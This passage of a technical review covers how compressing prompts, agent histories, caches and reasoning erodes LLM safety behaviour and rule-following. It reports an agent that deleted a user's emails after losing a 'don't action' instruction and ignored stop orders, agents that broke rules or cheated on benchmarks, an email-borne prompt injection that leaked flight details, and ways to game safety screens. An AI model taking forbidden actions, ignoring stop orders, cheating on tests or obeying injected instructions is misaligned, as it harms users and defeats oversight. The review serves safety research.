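Failures like these are easy to notice, which is mildly reassuring. But Hou and Yang left the tools' own checks in place, so an attempt to break a rule may have produced a tool error. A live tool without such a check might carry out the call.

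They argue that developers should test each shortened set of instructions in the agent's own environment, because the best method varied so much from one set to another. At the 35 percent budget, rule selection beat rewriting by an average of 19 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.6 to 40.6. Rule selection was 84 points better for sorting incidents but 23 points worse for delegating access. With results this varied, a developer could predict little from a compression percentage used for another agent.

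The weighted share of rules that survive shortening is a possible alternative to similarity as a measure. For the rule-selection method, this share had a correlation of 0.67 with task success across 45 shortened texts. Part of that correlation probably reflects length, since longer texts keep more rules and also work better. Hou and Yang sensibly avoid using the share to compare methods, because their own method maximises it directly and the comparison would be open to Goodhart's law.

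### When a summary drops a standing instruction

An agent's history grows as the agent works. When the history nears the limit of the context window, the software running the agent usually has the model summarize it, discards the old text and continues from the summary. This is called context compaction.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of an agent in this way. She had connected OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that ran on her own computer, to her email. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she wrote that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to Fortune (2026), this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost the instruction in the process. It began deleting emails, and she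 had to run to the computer to stop it.

Yue attributed the incident to compaction, but nobody has confirmed this independently. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it attempted to delete emails. The loss of the instruction during compaction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued despite three orders to stop, which Yue sent within about three minutes. A summary is unlikely to have removed messages that recent.

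Her weeks of testing had the same weakness as a perplexity test run with an uncompressed KV cache. The small inbox never filled the context window, so she had tested the agent without the context compression that would occur in use.

#### Removing and restoring the rule

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that compaction can cause such failures. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule and a long stretch of harmless work, then asked them to do something the rule forbade. In one task, the rule forbade emailing outside addresses and the request was to email one. A program checked whether the agent's tool call broke the rule.

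With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, models broke rules in 30 percent of runs, ranging from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Three judge models rechecked 81 of the compacted histories. By majority vote, 18 histories still contained the rule, and no agent broke it in those runs. Agents broke it in 40 percent of the other 63 runs.

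Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 60 percent of runs when its summary omitted them, and in none when Chen put them back into the same summary. It also obeyed them when given an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone didn't cause the violations.

Chen concludes that rule violations depend on the model that writes the summary and not on the one that acts. The effect of the summary writer is well supported, since GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of runs with its own summaries and in 53 percent with DeepSeek's. But the acting model matters too. With summaries written by DeepSeek, DeepSeek itself broke the rules in 93 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 33 percent. Each figure comes from just 15 runs.

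The losses were greatest for rules specific to a company. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules such as a spending limit and by 6 points for general safety norms such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models are trained to respect the general norms, so they often follow them even when the text leaves them out, but they can get a $100 spending limit only from the text.

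Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, and a looser limit did less harm. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent. A simple remedy is to exempt the rules from compaction and reinsert them verbatim after each summary. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero, and the agents still completed 99 percent of permitted requests.

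#### Task scores that hardly change

Task accuracy is the most persuasive of the usual proxies because it measures what the agent does. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested it with frontier models on tasks that take hours. In ProgramBench, one of their benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not inspect. To prevent cheating, the prompt forbids the agent from copying the original, using the internet, or deriving its version from the original.

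For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, forcing compaction earlier, and so more often, made no measurable difference to task scores. The request for a summary explicitly asked the model to keep constraints, but the first summary in a run still lacked an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth lacked 1.93. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule doesn't come back. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked an average of 2.73 of the three rules, but its ProgramBench score stayed roughly flat however early compaction began.

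Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the agent's ability to reread its own code from disk after a compaction. It cannot recover the rules this way, because they exist only in the conversation. They found a similar difference among 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2 percent of the instructions about what to build, 35.9 percent of those about how to work, and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone.

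Overall, 81 percent of the instructions survived. In an earlier study that Salle and colleagues cite, only about 17 percent survived, but that study used mostly open-weight models and simulated compaction by cutting off the history at 100,000 tokens. The rate depends on the model and the setup, so neither figure is a good estimate for an untested agent.

In their runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so they can't show that losing the rules caused it. Chen's experiment shows that causal link, though in short simulated tasks.

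They hypothesise that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions. Goodhart's law could make this worse. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model to summarise its own work as part of reinforcement learning. If a developer rewards only finished tasks, training will favour summaries that help to finish them, and a prohibition that the reward doesn't check takes up space in the summary without raising the score. This would be the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because training changes the summaries to raise the score. It isn't yet known whether this makes models drop more prohibitions.

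### Keeping signs of risk in a long history

Operators also need to detect misconduct in an agent's history, and the evidence may be spread over many steps that look harmless one at a time. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a detector that condenses this evidence without throwing the original text away. It works in two stages:

$$S=C\big([E;q_1,\dots,q_{16}]\big)_{\text{last 16}},\qquad \hat p=\sigma\big(w^{\top}h_{\text{end}}(R([E;S]))\big)$$

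*E* is the full history in the model's internal numerical form. The compressor *C* reads it together with 16 trainable vectors *q*, and its outputs at those 16 positions form the condensed evidence *S*. A second model, the reader *R*, receives the history and *S*. The reader's final internal state *h*, weighted by *w*, gives the probability *p̂* that the history is unsafe. The formula leaves out two linear maps that convert between the models' internal formats.

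No test compares TRACE with an ordinary summary. The closest comparison is with MAGE, an earlier detector that keeps a written memory of 512 tokens and updates it as each step arrives. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, TRACE correctly classified 91.6 percent of the cases in one benchmark of agent histories, compared with 83.1 percent for MAGE. On two other benchmarks, TRACE was ahead by only about one point.

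The difference was much larger for long texts. When Hong and colleagues extended the context from nothing to more than 8,000 words by adding less and less relevant paragraphs, TRACE's score fell from about 79 to 76 percent and MAGE's from about 78 to 55 percent. They attribute MAGE's larger drop to its having to select what to record before later steps show what matters, while TRACE reads the whole history first. This explanation fits the results by type of evidence, where TRACE led by 9 points when a few clear signs of risk lay in a long harmless text and by 19 when an early clue mattered only much later.

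But the two detectors differ in more than timing, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the condensed evidence. Hong and colleagues also replaced *S* with the evidence from a different history of similar length and the same safety label. Accuracy on one benchmark fell from 92.1 to 82.5 percent, which suggests that the reader uses information specific to the case.

TRACE doesn't save tokens, since it adds 16 vectors to the full text, and it used about twice as much memory as an ordinary fine-tuned detector. It also missed some serious cases. In one that it classified as safe, a user asked an agent to read an email, and the agent followed an instruction in the email to send the user's flight details to a third party.

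### Written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers shorten it to save time and money, and they judge the result almost entirely by accuracy and tokens saved. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also measured safety, using HarmBench's 400 harmful requests and 176 tasks from AgentHarm, which asks an agent to carry out harmful jobs in several steps with tools.

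The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. L1 uses reinforcement learning to control how long the model reasons. "Be concise" is an instruction added to the prompt. TokenSkip removes tokens from the reasoning, and the last method trains the model on pairs of answers in which the better one is also shorter. MMLU-ProX is a multilingual knowledge test.

| Method | HarmBench answers judged safe (%) | AgentHarm completion (%) | Tokens per HarmBench answer | MMLU-ProX accuracy (%) |
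|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.8 | 55.5 | 682 | 65.9 |
| L1, Exact version | 58.8 | 61.7 | 553 | 68.2 |
| L1, Max version | 58.0 | 61.3 | 505 | 67.2 |
| "Be concise" | 63.0 | 52.0 | 880 | 69.0 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 54.3 | 500 | 60.3 |
| Preference training | 65.0 | 55.4 | 648 | 65.6 |

L1 would do very well on the usual measures. Its Exact version used 41 percent fewer tokens on MMLU-ProX and answered more questions correctly, but its rate of safe answers to harmful requests fell by 10 percentage points. That drop is unlikely to be due to sampling error, though the 3.8-point drop after preference training could easily be.

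Zeng and colleagues suggest that training for brevity may overwrite what the model learned about safety, or that the model may need the longer reasoning to notice that a request is harmful. The results in the table suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. TokenSkip and the Max version of L1 produced answers of nearly equal length, but TokenSkip lost 3.5 points and L1 lost 10.8. Telling the model to be concise made its answers to harmful requests longer, but fewer of them were safe.

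The AgentHarm results are less certain. They come from 44 basic tasks, each in four versions. Even if all 176 were independent, the margin of error on a score could be about 7 points, which is larger than any change in the table.

There is also a problem with what AgentHarm measures. An agent's score depends on both its willingness and its ability:

$$\text{harmful completion}=\text{share attempted}\times\text{average completion of those attempted}$$

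Suppose a reference model attempts 60 percent of the harmful tasks and completes 90 percent of the work in them, for a score of 54 percent. A compressed model attempts 90 percent but completes only 40 percent of the work, so it scores 36 percent and looks safer, although it refuses far less often. Zeng and colleagues found that small models often score near zero because they can't do the tasks, so they left those models out of the AgentHarm results. Any compression that damages an agent's skills can likewise make it look safer than it is. A tester can detect this by counting refusals separately and giving the agent harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

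Shorter reasoning doesn't always make a model less safe. The same preference training raised an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1's share of safe HarmBench answers from 71.5 to 82.2 percent and cut the length of those answers by almost three-quarters. The training pairs came from two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Stanford Human Preferences, and Zeng and colleagues don't separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

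They also propose an efficiency score for comparing methods across models:

$$E=\left(\frac{\text{score}}{\text{score}_{\text{original}}}\right)^{2}\sqrt{\frac{\text{length}_{\text{original}}}{\text{length}}}$$

A value of *E* above 1 counts as a net benefit. They calculate *E* separately for each benchmark, so better language skills can't offset a loss of safety, but saved tokens still can. If a method halves the length of the answers, *E* stays at 1 or above until the safety score has fallen by 16 percent of its original value. Training QwQ-32B-Preview, a 32-billion-parameter model, to shorten its reasoning halved the length of its answers and lowered its share of safe HarmBench answers from 64.2 to 54.2 percent, yet *E* was 1.02.

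## Replacement screens and direct safety tests

A developer who can't rely on perplexity or fidelity can look for a better proxy or test the model's behaviour directly. Three of the papers discussed earlier propose new screens, each designed to detect the failure its paper describes. One screen needs only the model's weights, and the other two need harmful prompts.

### Two numbers from the compression error

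Kennedy and Kennedy designed their screen for low-rank builds that invent procedure steps. For each weight matrix *t*, the software subtracts the build's weights from the reference model's weights *W_t* to get the error *D_t*. It then calculates two numbers over all the matrices:

$$\text{coherent fraction}=\frac{\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i^2(D_t)}{\sum_t\|D_t\|^2},\qquad \text{error rate}=\frac{\sum_t\|D_t\|^2}{\sum_t\|W_t\|^2}$$

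The coherent fraction is the share of the squared error that lies along the eight strongest directions of each matrix. The error rate is the size of the error relative to the weights. The screen flags a build if its coherent fraction exceeds 0.007 and its error rate exceeds 0.01.

| Build | Coherent fraction | Error rate | Extra invented steps per query | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, mild truncation | 0.0080 | 0.0159 | 1.729 | flagged |
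| Mistral, stronger truncation | 0.0079 | 0.0310 | 2.931 | flagged |
| Mistral, pruned | 0.0054 | 0.0319 | −0.146 | passed |
| Llama, mild truncation | 0.0090 | 0.0065 | 0.056 | passed |
| Llama, stronger truncation | 0.0090 | 0.0121 | 1.285 | flagged |
| Llama, pruned | 0.0060 | 0.0073 | 0.069 | passed |

All six verdicts match Kennedy and Kennedy's labels. Neither number would be enough alone, because the coherent fraction would flag the mildly truncated Llama and the error rate would flag the pruned Mistral. Multiplying them doesn't work either, because the product is 0.00017 for the pruned Mistral, which passed the behaviour test, but only 0.00013 and 0.00011 for two builds that failed it. This counts against the paper's explanation that the coherent fraction times the error rate determines the harm.

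Kennedy and Kennedy chose the thresholds using these same six builds, so six correct verdicts say little about the next build. Only three of the six are failures. When a screen detects all *n* failures, the lower end of the 95 percent Wilson interval for its detection rate is

$$\frac{n}{n+1.96^2}$$

which is 0.44 for three out of three. The results are therefore compatible with a screen that misses more than half of all bad builds.

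The pruned Llama's label is also debatable. It invented only 0.069 extra steps per query, but the confidence interval (0.021 to 0.125) excludes zero. Kennedy and Kennedy treated such an interval as a failure for a truncated Qwen build. By that standard, the screen missed one failure in four.

The threshold for the coherent fraction is probably specific to models of this size. In an *m* × *n* matrix of independent random errors, the largest squared singular values are close to (√*m* + √*n*)² times the variance of one entry, and the total squared error is about *mn* times that variance. With Mistral's matrix sizes and equally strong noise everywhere, the coherent fraction is about 0.0055, which is almost the same as for the pruned builds and only slightly below the threshold. Llama-3.1-8B has the same matrix sizes as Mistral-7B, so it isn't surprising that one threshold worked for both.

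For a truncated matrix that has lost *r* directions of equal strength, the coherent fraction is 8/*r*, or 0.008 if *r* is 1,000. A model twice as wide that lost the same share of its directions would lose 2,000 and have a coherent fraction of 0.004. The screen would pass this model regardless of how many made-up steps its output contained.

Kennedy and Kennedy also calculated the two numbers for nine truncation levels and nine pruning levels of each model. Most of these builds had no behaviour test, so their results are only predictions. For example, the screen flags a Llama with half its weights removed, but nobody knows whether that build invents steps. The screen would probably pass the coarsely quantized build that did invent steps, because rounding error is mostly unstructured. Kennedy and Kennedy limit their claim to truncation and pruning.

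### The wording of refusals

Chat models often refuse with a few stock phrases. Kadadekar found that builds that had lost many refusals also worded the remaining ones less consistently, and turned this into the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI). It uses four features of a model's refusals: the share that begin with the most common opening, the number of different openings per refusal, the entropy of the openings (a measure of how varied they are), and the average length. If Δ*fᵢ* is the change in feature *i* from the baseline to the build, then

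$$\mathrm{RTSI}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i\,\frac{|\Delta f_i|-\min|\Delta f_i|}{\max|\Delta f_i|-\min|\Delta f_i|}$$

where the minimum and maximum are over all 45 compressed builds in the audit. The weight *wᵢ* is proportional to the strength of the feature's correlation with lost refusals in those same builds. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and a developer should test any other build directly.

The index flagged 22 of the 45 builds, including all ten whose refusals had fallen while quality held or nearly held. The Wilson lower bound on this ten-out-of-ten detection rate is 0.72. Kadadekar also left out each build in turn, recalculated the weights and ranges from the other 44, and got the same result. This is a weak check, because the features and cutoffs stayed the same and the other builds of the same model remained in the data. Leaving out every build of one model at a time would better test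 how the index works on a new model.

A much simpler rule, based on the format in the file name, does almost as well. It flags every AWQ and GPTQ build and every 2-bit and 3-bit llama.cpp build. That comes to 23 builds, including all ten dangerous ones, so using the index instead saves one safety test. The simple rule also comes from looking at the results, but it needs no harmful prompts.

To calculate the index, a developer has to run the build on harmful prompts and pick out the refusals, so the developer could just count them. Kadadekar reports that the change in refusal rate found only eight of the ten dangerous builds when it flagged about as many builds as the index did. This is hard to understand, because the definition of a dangerous build includes a fall of at least 10 points in the refusal rate.

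The index can also fail badly when a model refuses nothing. Kadadekar applied it to public data on two unrelated models, one of which refused none of 100 requests. With no refusals to analyse, the index gave that model a score of 0.0, which nominally means low risk. The software marked the inputs as missing, but a developer would have to treat that mark as a failure.

### The 35-minute cache audit

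The audit that Xu and colleagues propose for compressed KV caches looks for the cause of lost refusals and recommends a fix. It has four steps:

1. Round the cache of one layer at a time to the planned precision, keep the other layers at 16 bits, and measure the share of refusals lost on at least 50 prompts. The layer with the largest loss is the critical layer.
2. Count the layers that lose more than 10 percent, and more than 20 percent, of refusals on their own.
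3. At the critical layer, compare the loss when all channels share one rounding scale with the loss when each channel has its own.
4. Choose a fix from the results of steps 2 and 3.

The comparison in step 3 gives a number called the per-channel reduction:

$$\mathrm{PCR}=1-\frac{\text{loss with separate scales}}{\text{loss with one shared scale}}$$

If PCR is below 30 percent, finer scales hardly help, and the rule is to keep the critical layers at 16 bits. If PCR is above 70 percent, the rule is to give each group of 64 channels its own scale. If PCR is between the two, or if it is high but many layers are affected, the developer should do both.

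The whole procedure takes about 35 GPU-minutes, so Xu and colleagues call it a "35-Minute Audit" in the subtitle of the version listed for the ICML 2026 conference. In the eight models with substantial losses, the recommended fix prevented 52 to 98 percent of the losses. The extra cache memory was between 3 and 7 percent for seven of these models, but 47 percent for Phi-3.5-mini. Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B still lost about 7 percent of their refusals after the fix.

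However, the recommended fixes often don't follow the rule. Qwen-2.5-7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Yi-1.5-9B all have a PCR between 50 and 56 percent, so each should get both protections. Qwen and Phi got only 16-bit layers, and Yi got only finer scales. Mistral-7B and Mixtral have a high PCR and many affected layers, but they too got only finer scales. The good results therefore partly reflect judgments that another developer couldn't reproduce from the four steps.

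Some PCR values also depend on very few prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, rounding the critical layer removed 5.4 percent of refusals, or about three in a set of a few dozen. The model's PCR of 100 percent means that these few refusals came back. Xu and colleagues advise using more prompts when the confidence interval for PCR crosses one of the rule's boundaries.

The audit's recommended fix prevented 97.2 percent of the losses in OLMo-2-7B, the one model tested from a new family. This is the best evidence for any of the three screens because the audit was designed without using that model, but it is a single success. In the four models where several fixes were compared, the best one was always either finer scales or keeping the first two layers at 16 bits. A developer could try both, measure refusals directly, and keep the better one without calculating PCR.

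### Software tuned to pass a screen

Nobody designed the compressed models in the three papers to pass these screens. If the screens became acceptance tests, developers would add them to their compression software as constraints.

With the two-number test, software that looks for the smallest acceptable build would stop just below an error rate of 0.01. The nearest truncated builds with behaviour tests on either side have rates of 0.0065 and 0.0121, so nobody has observed how builds behave where the software would stop. The error rate is also a total over the whole model, so the software could concentrate the damage in one layer. If a layer holds 1/32 of the squared weights, the software can discard 30 percent of that layer and leave the rest of the model alone, for an error rate of 0.0094. The build would pass the test regardless of how this affected its behaviour.

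RTSI is easier to manipulate because it measures the wording of the refusals that remain. A little extra training could teach a build to begin every refusal with the original model's most common opening sentence. The build's RTSI score would then fall even if it still complied with half of the harmful requests. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, since the training changes a symptom of lost refusals without restoring the refusals themselves.

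The cache audit measures refusals directly, so a developer can't pass it by improving only an indirect indicator. But it counts only refusals that turn into compliance, so a configuration that refuses every request would get a perfect score. Very low precision can cause widespread over-refusal. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B's refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.0 to 85.2 percent, even as it complied with more than half of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. A gate based on the audit would also need to limit refusals of harmless requests.

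### Protecting safety during compression

Instead of screening finished builds, a developer can try to compress a model in a way that spares its safety behaviour. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, store the most safety-relevant weights at full precision. They give each weight θ a score:

$$S(\theta)=I_{\text{safe}}(\theta)-\beta\,I_{\text{general}}(\theta)$$

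Here *I* is the average squared gradient of a loss with respect to a weight, which estimates how much the loss depends on that weight. The safety loss comes from 128 AdvBench examples and the general loss from ordinary instructions. A second score does the same for fairness. The software adds the two scores, keeps the 60 percent of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits, and quantizes the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

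The method mostly avoids optimising the measure later used to judge it. Al Hakim and colleagues used AdvBench prompts to select the weights to protect, then tested safety on four other collections of prompts and questions. The separation is less clear for fairness, because they scored weights on one part of the StereoSet collection and tested on another. A company that used AdvBench refusals as its acceptance test, as Kadadekar and Xu and colleagues did, would judge the build on the same prompts used to select its protected weights.

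The results are surprisingly good. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to MultiJail, a set of harmful instructions in several languages.

| Model and language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
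| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |

Keeping weights unchanged should at best restore the original model's behaviour. A gain of 51 points over the original in Korean means the method also had some other effect, and the compressed model may refuse more often in Korean and Arabic. AlpacaEval, the test of general usefulness that Al Hakim and colleagues used, is in English and wouldn't detect those extra refusals. Keeping a random 60 percent of the weights unchanged would show whether it matters which weights are kept.

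The method also gives up much of the benefit of compression. With 60 percent of weights at 16 bits and 40 percent at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, more than an ordinary 8-bit build. An 8-bit build of the same Llama gave safe answers to 83.1 percent of the English prompts, practically the same as the original. Protecting only 20 percent of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits. On another set of harmful prompts, HEx-PHI, this version did slightly better than the 60 percent version, though its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by about 2 points.

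### Direct testing as acceptance sampling

Factories have long faced a similar problem. An inspector who can't examine every item in a batch tests a random sample and accepts the batch if it contains few enough defects. This is called acceptance sampling, and its mathematics applies to a model's answers. If a build fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence:

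$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Kennedy and Kennedy's main test had 144 trials. If a test of that size finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1 percent takes 299 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. If the tester allows one failure, a bound of 0.1 percent takes about 4,700 trials.

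A build can easily pass a safety test by luck. One that fails once in 200 trials on average has almost a 50 percent chance of completing a 144-trial test without a failure. Retrying makes a lucky pass more likely. A build that fails 2 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of passing the same test, but a developer who makes ten such builds has a 43 percent chance that at least one passes. A new version of a rejected build should therefore get a larger test with new prompts.

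The trials must also be independent. Kennedy and Kennedy's 144 queries use only 24 procedures. If the queries carry as much information as 41 independent trials, as in the earlier example, finding no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 7 percent.

Few models are perfect before compression, so a developer often needs to know how much compression has changed the model. For refusals, the developer gives the original and compressed models the same prompts and subtracts the number of refusals gained from the number lost. If 10 percent of decisions flip, about equally in each direction, measuring the net change to within 2 percentage points takes about 960 prompts.

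These numbers are manageable for short answers. Kadadekar generated 48,603 answers for the safety tests in about 35 GPU-hours, and the judge model labelled 21,096 answers in about 15 GPU-hours. At those speeds, generating and labelling answers for 3,000 trials would take a little over four GPU-hours, so the screens save little computing time, at least for small models. Testing an agent that works for an hour on each task would take much longer, and a quick screen might help decide which builds to test first.

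### What a direct test stands in for

A direct test is also a proxy, because it uses a sample of prompts to represent the requests the model will receive in use. The 3/*n* bound applies only to requests like those in the sample, and the three examples below show how misleading such a sample can be.

Al Hakim and colleagues reported that GPTQ reduced Llama's share of safe answers on MultiJail by 4.6 percentage points in English and 16.5 in Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the drop in Arabic.

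Tests on single requests also don't reliably predict how a model will behave in conversations. Xu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache complied with 15.2 percent of the single requests it had previously refused, but with none of those it had refused in conversations where a user gradually built up trust or changed the subject. An agent's conversation may also include documents and tool results that no refusal test contains.

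The third problem is that attackers choose their requests. If a build complies with one harmful request in a thousand, someone who tries a thousand independent variations has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A determined search for failures is therefore much more useful than an average over a fixed set of prompts.

The label given to each answer is also a proxy for harm. A judge model may label a vague reply as compliance or miss a dangerous one. Still, a direct test requires fewer assumptions than perplexity. The tester has to assume that the prompts and labels are representative, but not that a model that predicts Wikipedia well also refuses to write malware.

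### A compressed table that engineers tried to prove safe

In aviation, researchers have gone beyond testing a compressed system. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn aircraft of a possible collision and advise a manoeuvre. Engineers work out the best advice for each situation in advance by scoring the options, and store the scores in a very large table. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network to reproduce the table, which reduced the storage by a factor of about 1,000.

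The network's loss function penalised differences from the table's numbers, with an added penalty for errors that changed which advice ranked highest, because a small numerical error matters little if the aircraft still gets the right advice. Simulated encounters between aircraft then tested the desired behaviour directly, and the network did better than the table on both safety and efficiency.

Simulations cover a finite number of encounters, and a network can behave unexpectedly in situations that weren't simulated. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore used software that calculates what advice a network can give anywhere in a region of situations. They combined this with limits on how aircraft move to work out every way an encounter could end. For some networks inspired by ACAS X, they proved that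 no collision would occur. When they loosened the limits on aircraft movement, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) later analysed networks that compressed an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They found encounters that ended in a collision even when they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed the advice immediately and an intruder that flew straight. Julian and Kochenderfer had proved different networks safe, so the two results don't conflict.

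A language model is much harder to verify in this way. A few numbers describe the position and speed of two aircraft, and everyone agrees what a collision is. A prompt, however, can be any text, and no formula defines a harmful answer. Narrower properties can be proved, such as a limit on the rounding error in one layer, but these are again measures of fidelity.

### Remedies for each variant

Garrabrant suggests different remedies for the four variants in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. For the regressional variant, he recommends a proxy that is more closely correlated with the goal, or a second proxy whose error is independent of the first. Developers can then select a build with one proxy and estimate its true quality with the other. In the earlier example with standard normal goal and error, a single measure has a correlation of 0.71 with the goal, and the average of two measures with independent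 errors has a correlation of 0.82. Perplexity and KL divergence on the same text wouldn't give this improvement because their errors are nearly the same, so a refusal test is a much better second proxy to use with perplexity.

Moderate optimisation helps with the extremal variant. Garrabrant mentions quantilization, picking at random from, say, the top tenth of options instead of taking the best one. A developer can do something similar by choosing a build that resembles those with a good safety record instead of the smallest build that passes. The chosen build will use somewhat more memory.

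For the causal variant, Garrabrant advises checking that the proxy causes the goal before changing the proxy. Perplexity doesn't cause safe behaviour, so lowering it directly is risky. Developers can check for a causal link with the experiment outlined earlier, in which two builds differ only in their calibration text. They can also keep the acceptance score out of the compression process and use it only to choose among finished builds.

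Garrabrant is least hopeful about the adversarial variant. He suggests keeping the proxy secret, which he thinks may work against ordinary adversaries but probably not against a superintelligent one. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) adds randomization, diversification and post-hoc specification, which means choosing the exact measure only after the work is finished. For a compressed model, a tester could draw new prompts from a large private pool for each build, use several kinds of test, and choose the final mix after the developer submits the weights.

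Secrecy wears off if a developer can submit builds repeatedly and see the scores. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, studied this with small models that learn grid puzzles. They reward a model for each reduction in its loss 𝓔 on a sealed test, one that the model can't inspect or change, and subtract any increase. The rewards over *T* steps then add up to the total improvement:

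$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathcal E_{t-1}-\mathcal E_t\big)=\mathcal E_0-\mathcal E_T$$

A model can't collect rewards by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing. With a finite set of *n* test items, the apparent improvement can exceed the true one by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between measured and true loss for any model the developer might reach. For *N* possible models and a loss between 0 and 1, with 95 percent confidence,

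$$\Delta\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/0.05)}{2n}}$$

For a refusal test with 500 prompts, this worst-case error is 6 percentage points for one build and 10 points for 300 builds chosen in advance. If the developer adapts each build to the previous result, *N* must also count the builds the developer would have submitted after different results. Even if the tester reveals only "pass" or "fail", 20 submissions allow about a million possible builds, which raises the error to 13 points.

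Mittal and Gupta also simulated an attacker who saw 8,000 scores from a 200-item test. When the tester released exact scores, the attacker's apparent improvement exceeded the true one by 3.24, about twice the permitted 1.64, in all 20 runs. Scoring on a new random subset each time reduced the excess to 1.37. Rounding the scores, releasing only one score, or reporting a new score only when it clearly beat the previous best reduced the excess to zero. The attack also never succeeded on tests with 3,200 items or more.

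These experiments didn't involve language models or compression, but an acceptance gate could use the same defences. The tester would keep the prompts private, limit the number of submissions, and replace the prompts after a few builds. Mittal and Gupta caution that a sealed test can still leave out something the developer cares about. For example, a sealed set of English refusal prompts would protect the score from tuning but would not detect a loss of refusals in Arabic.
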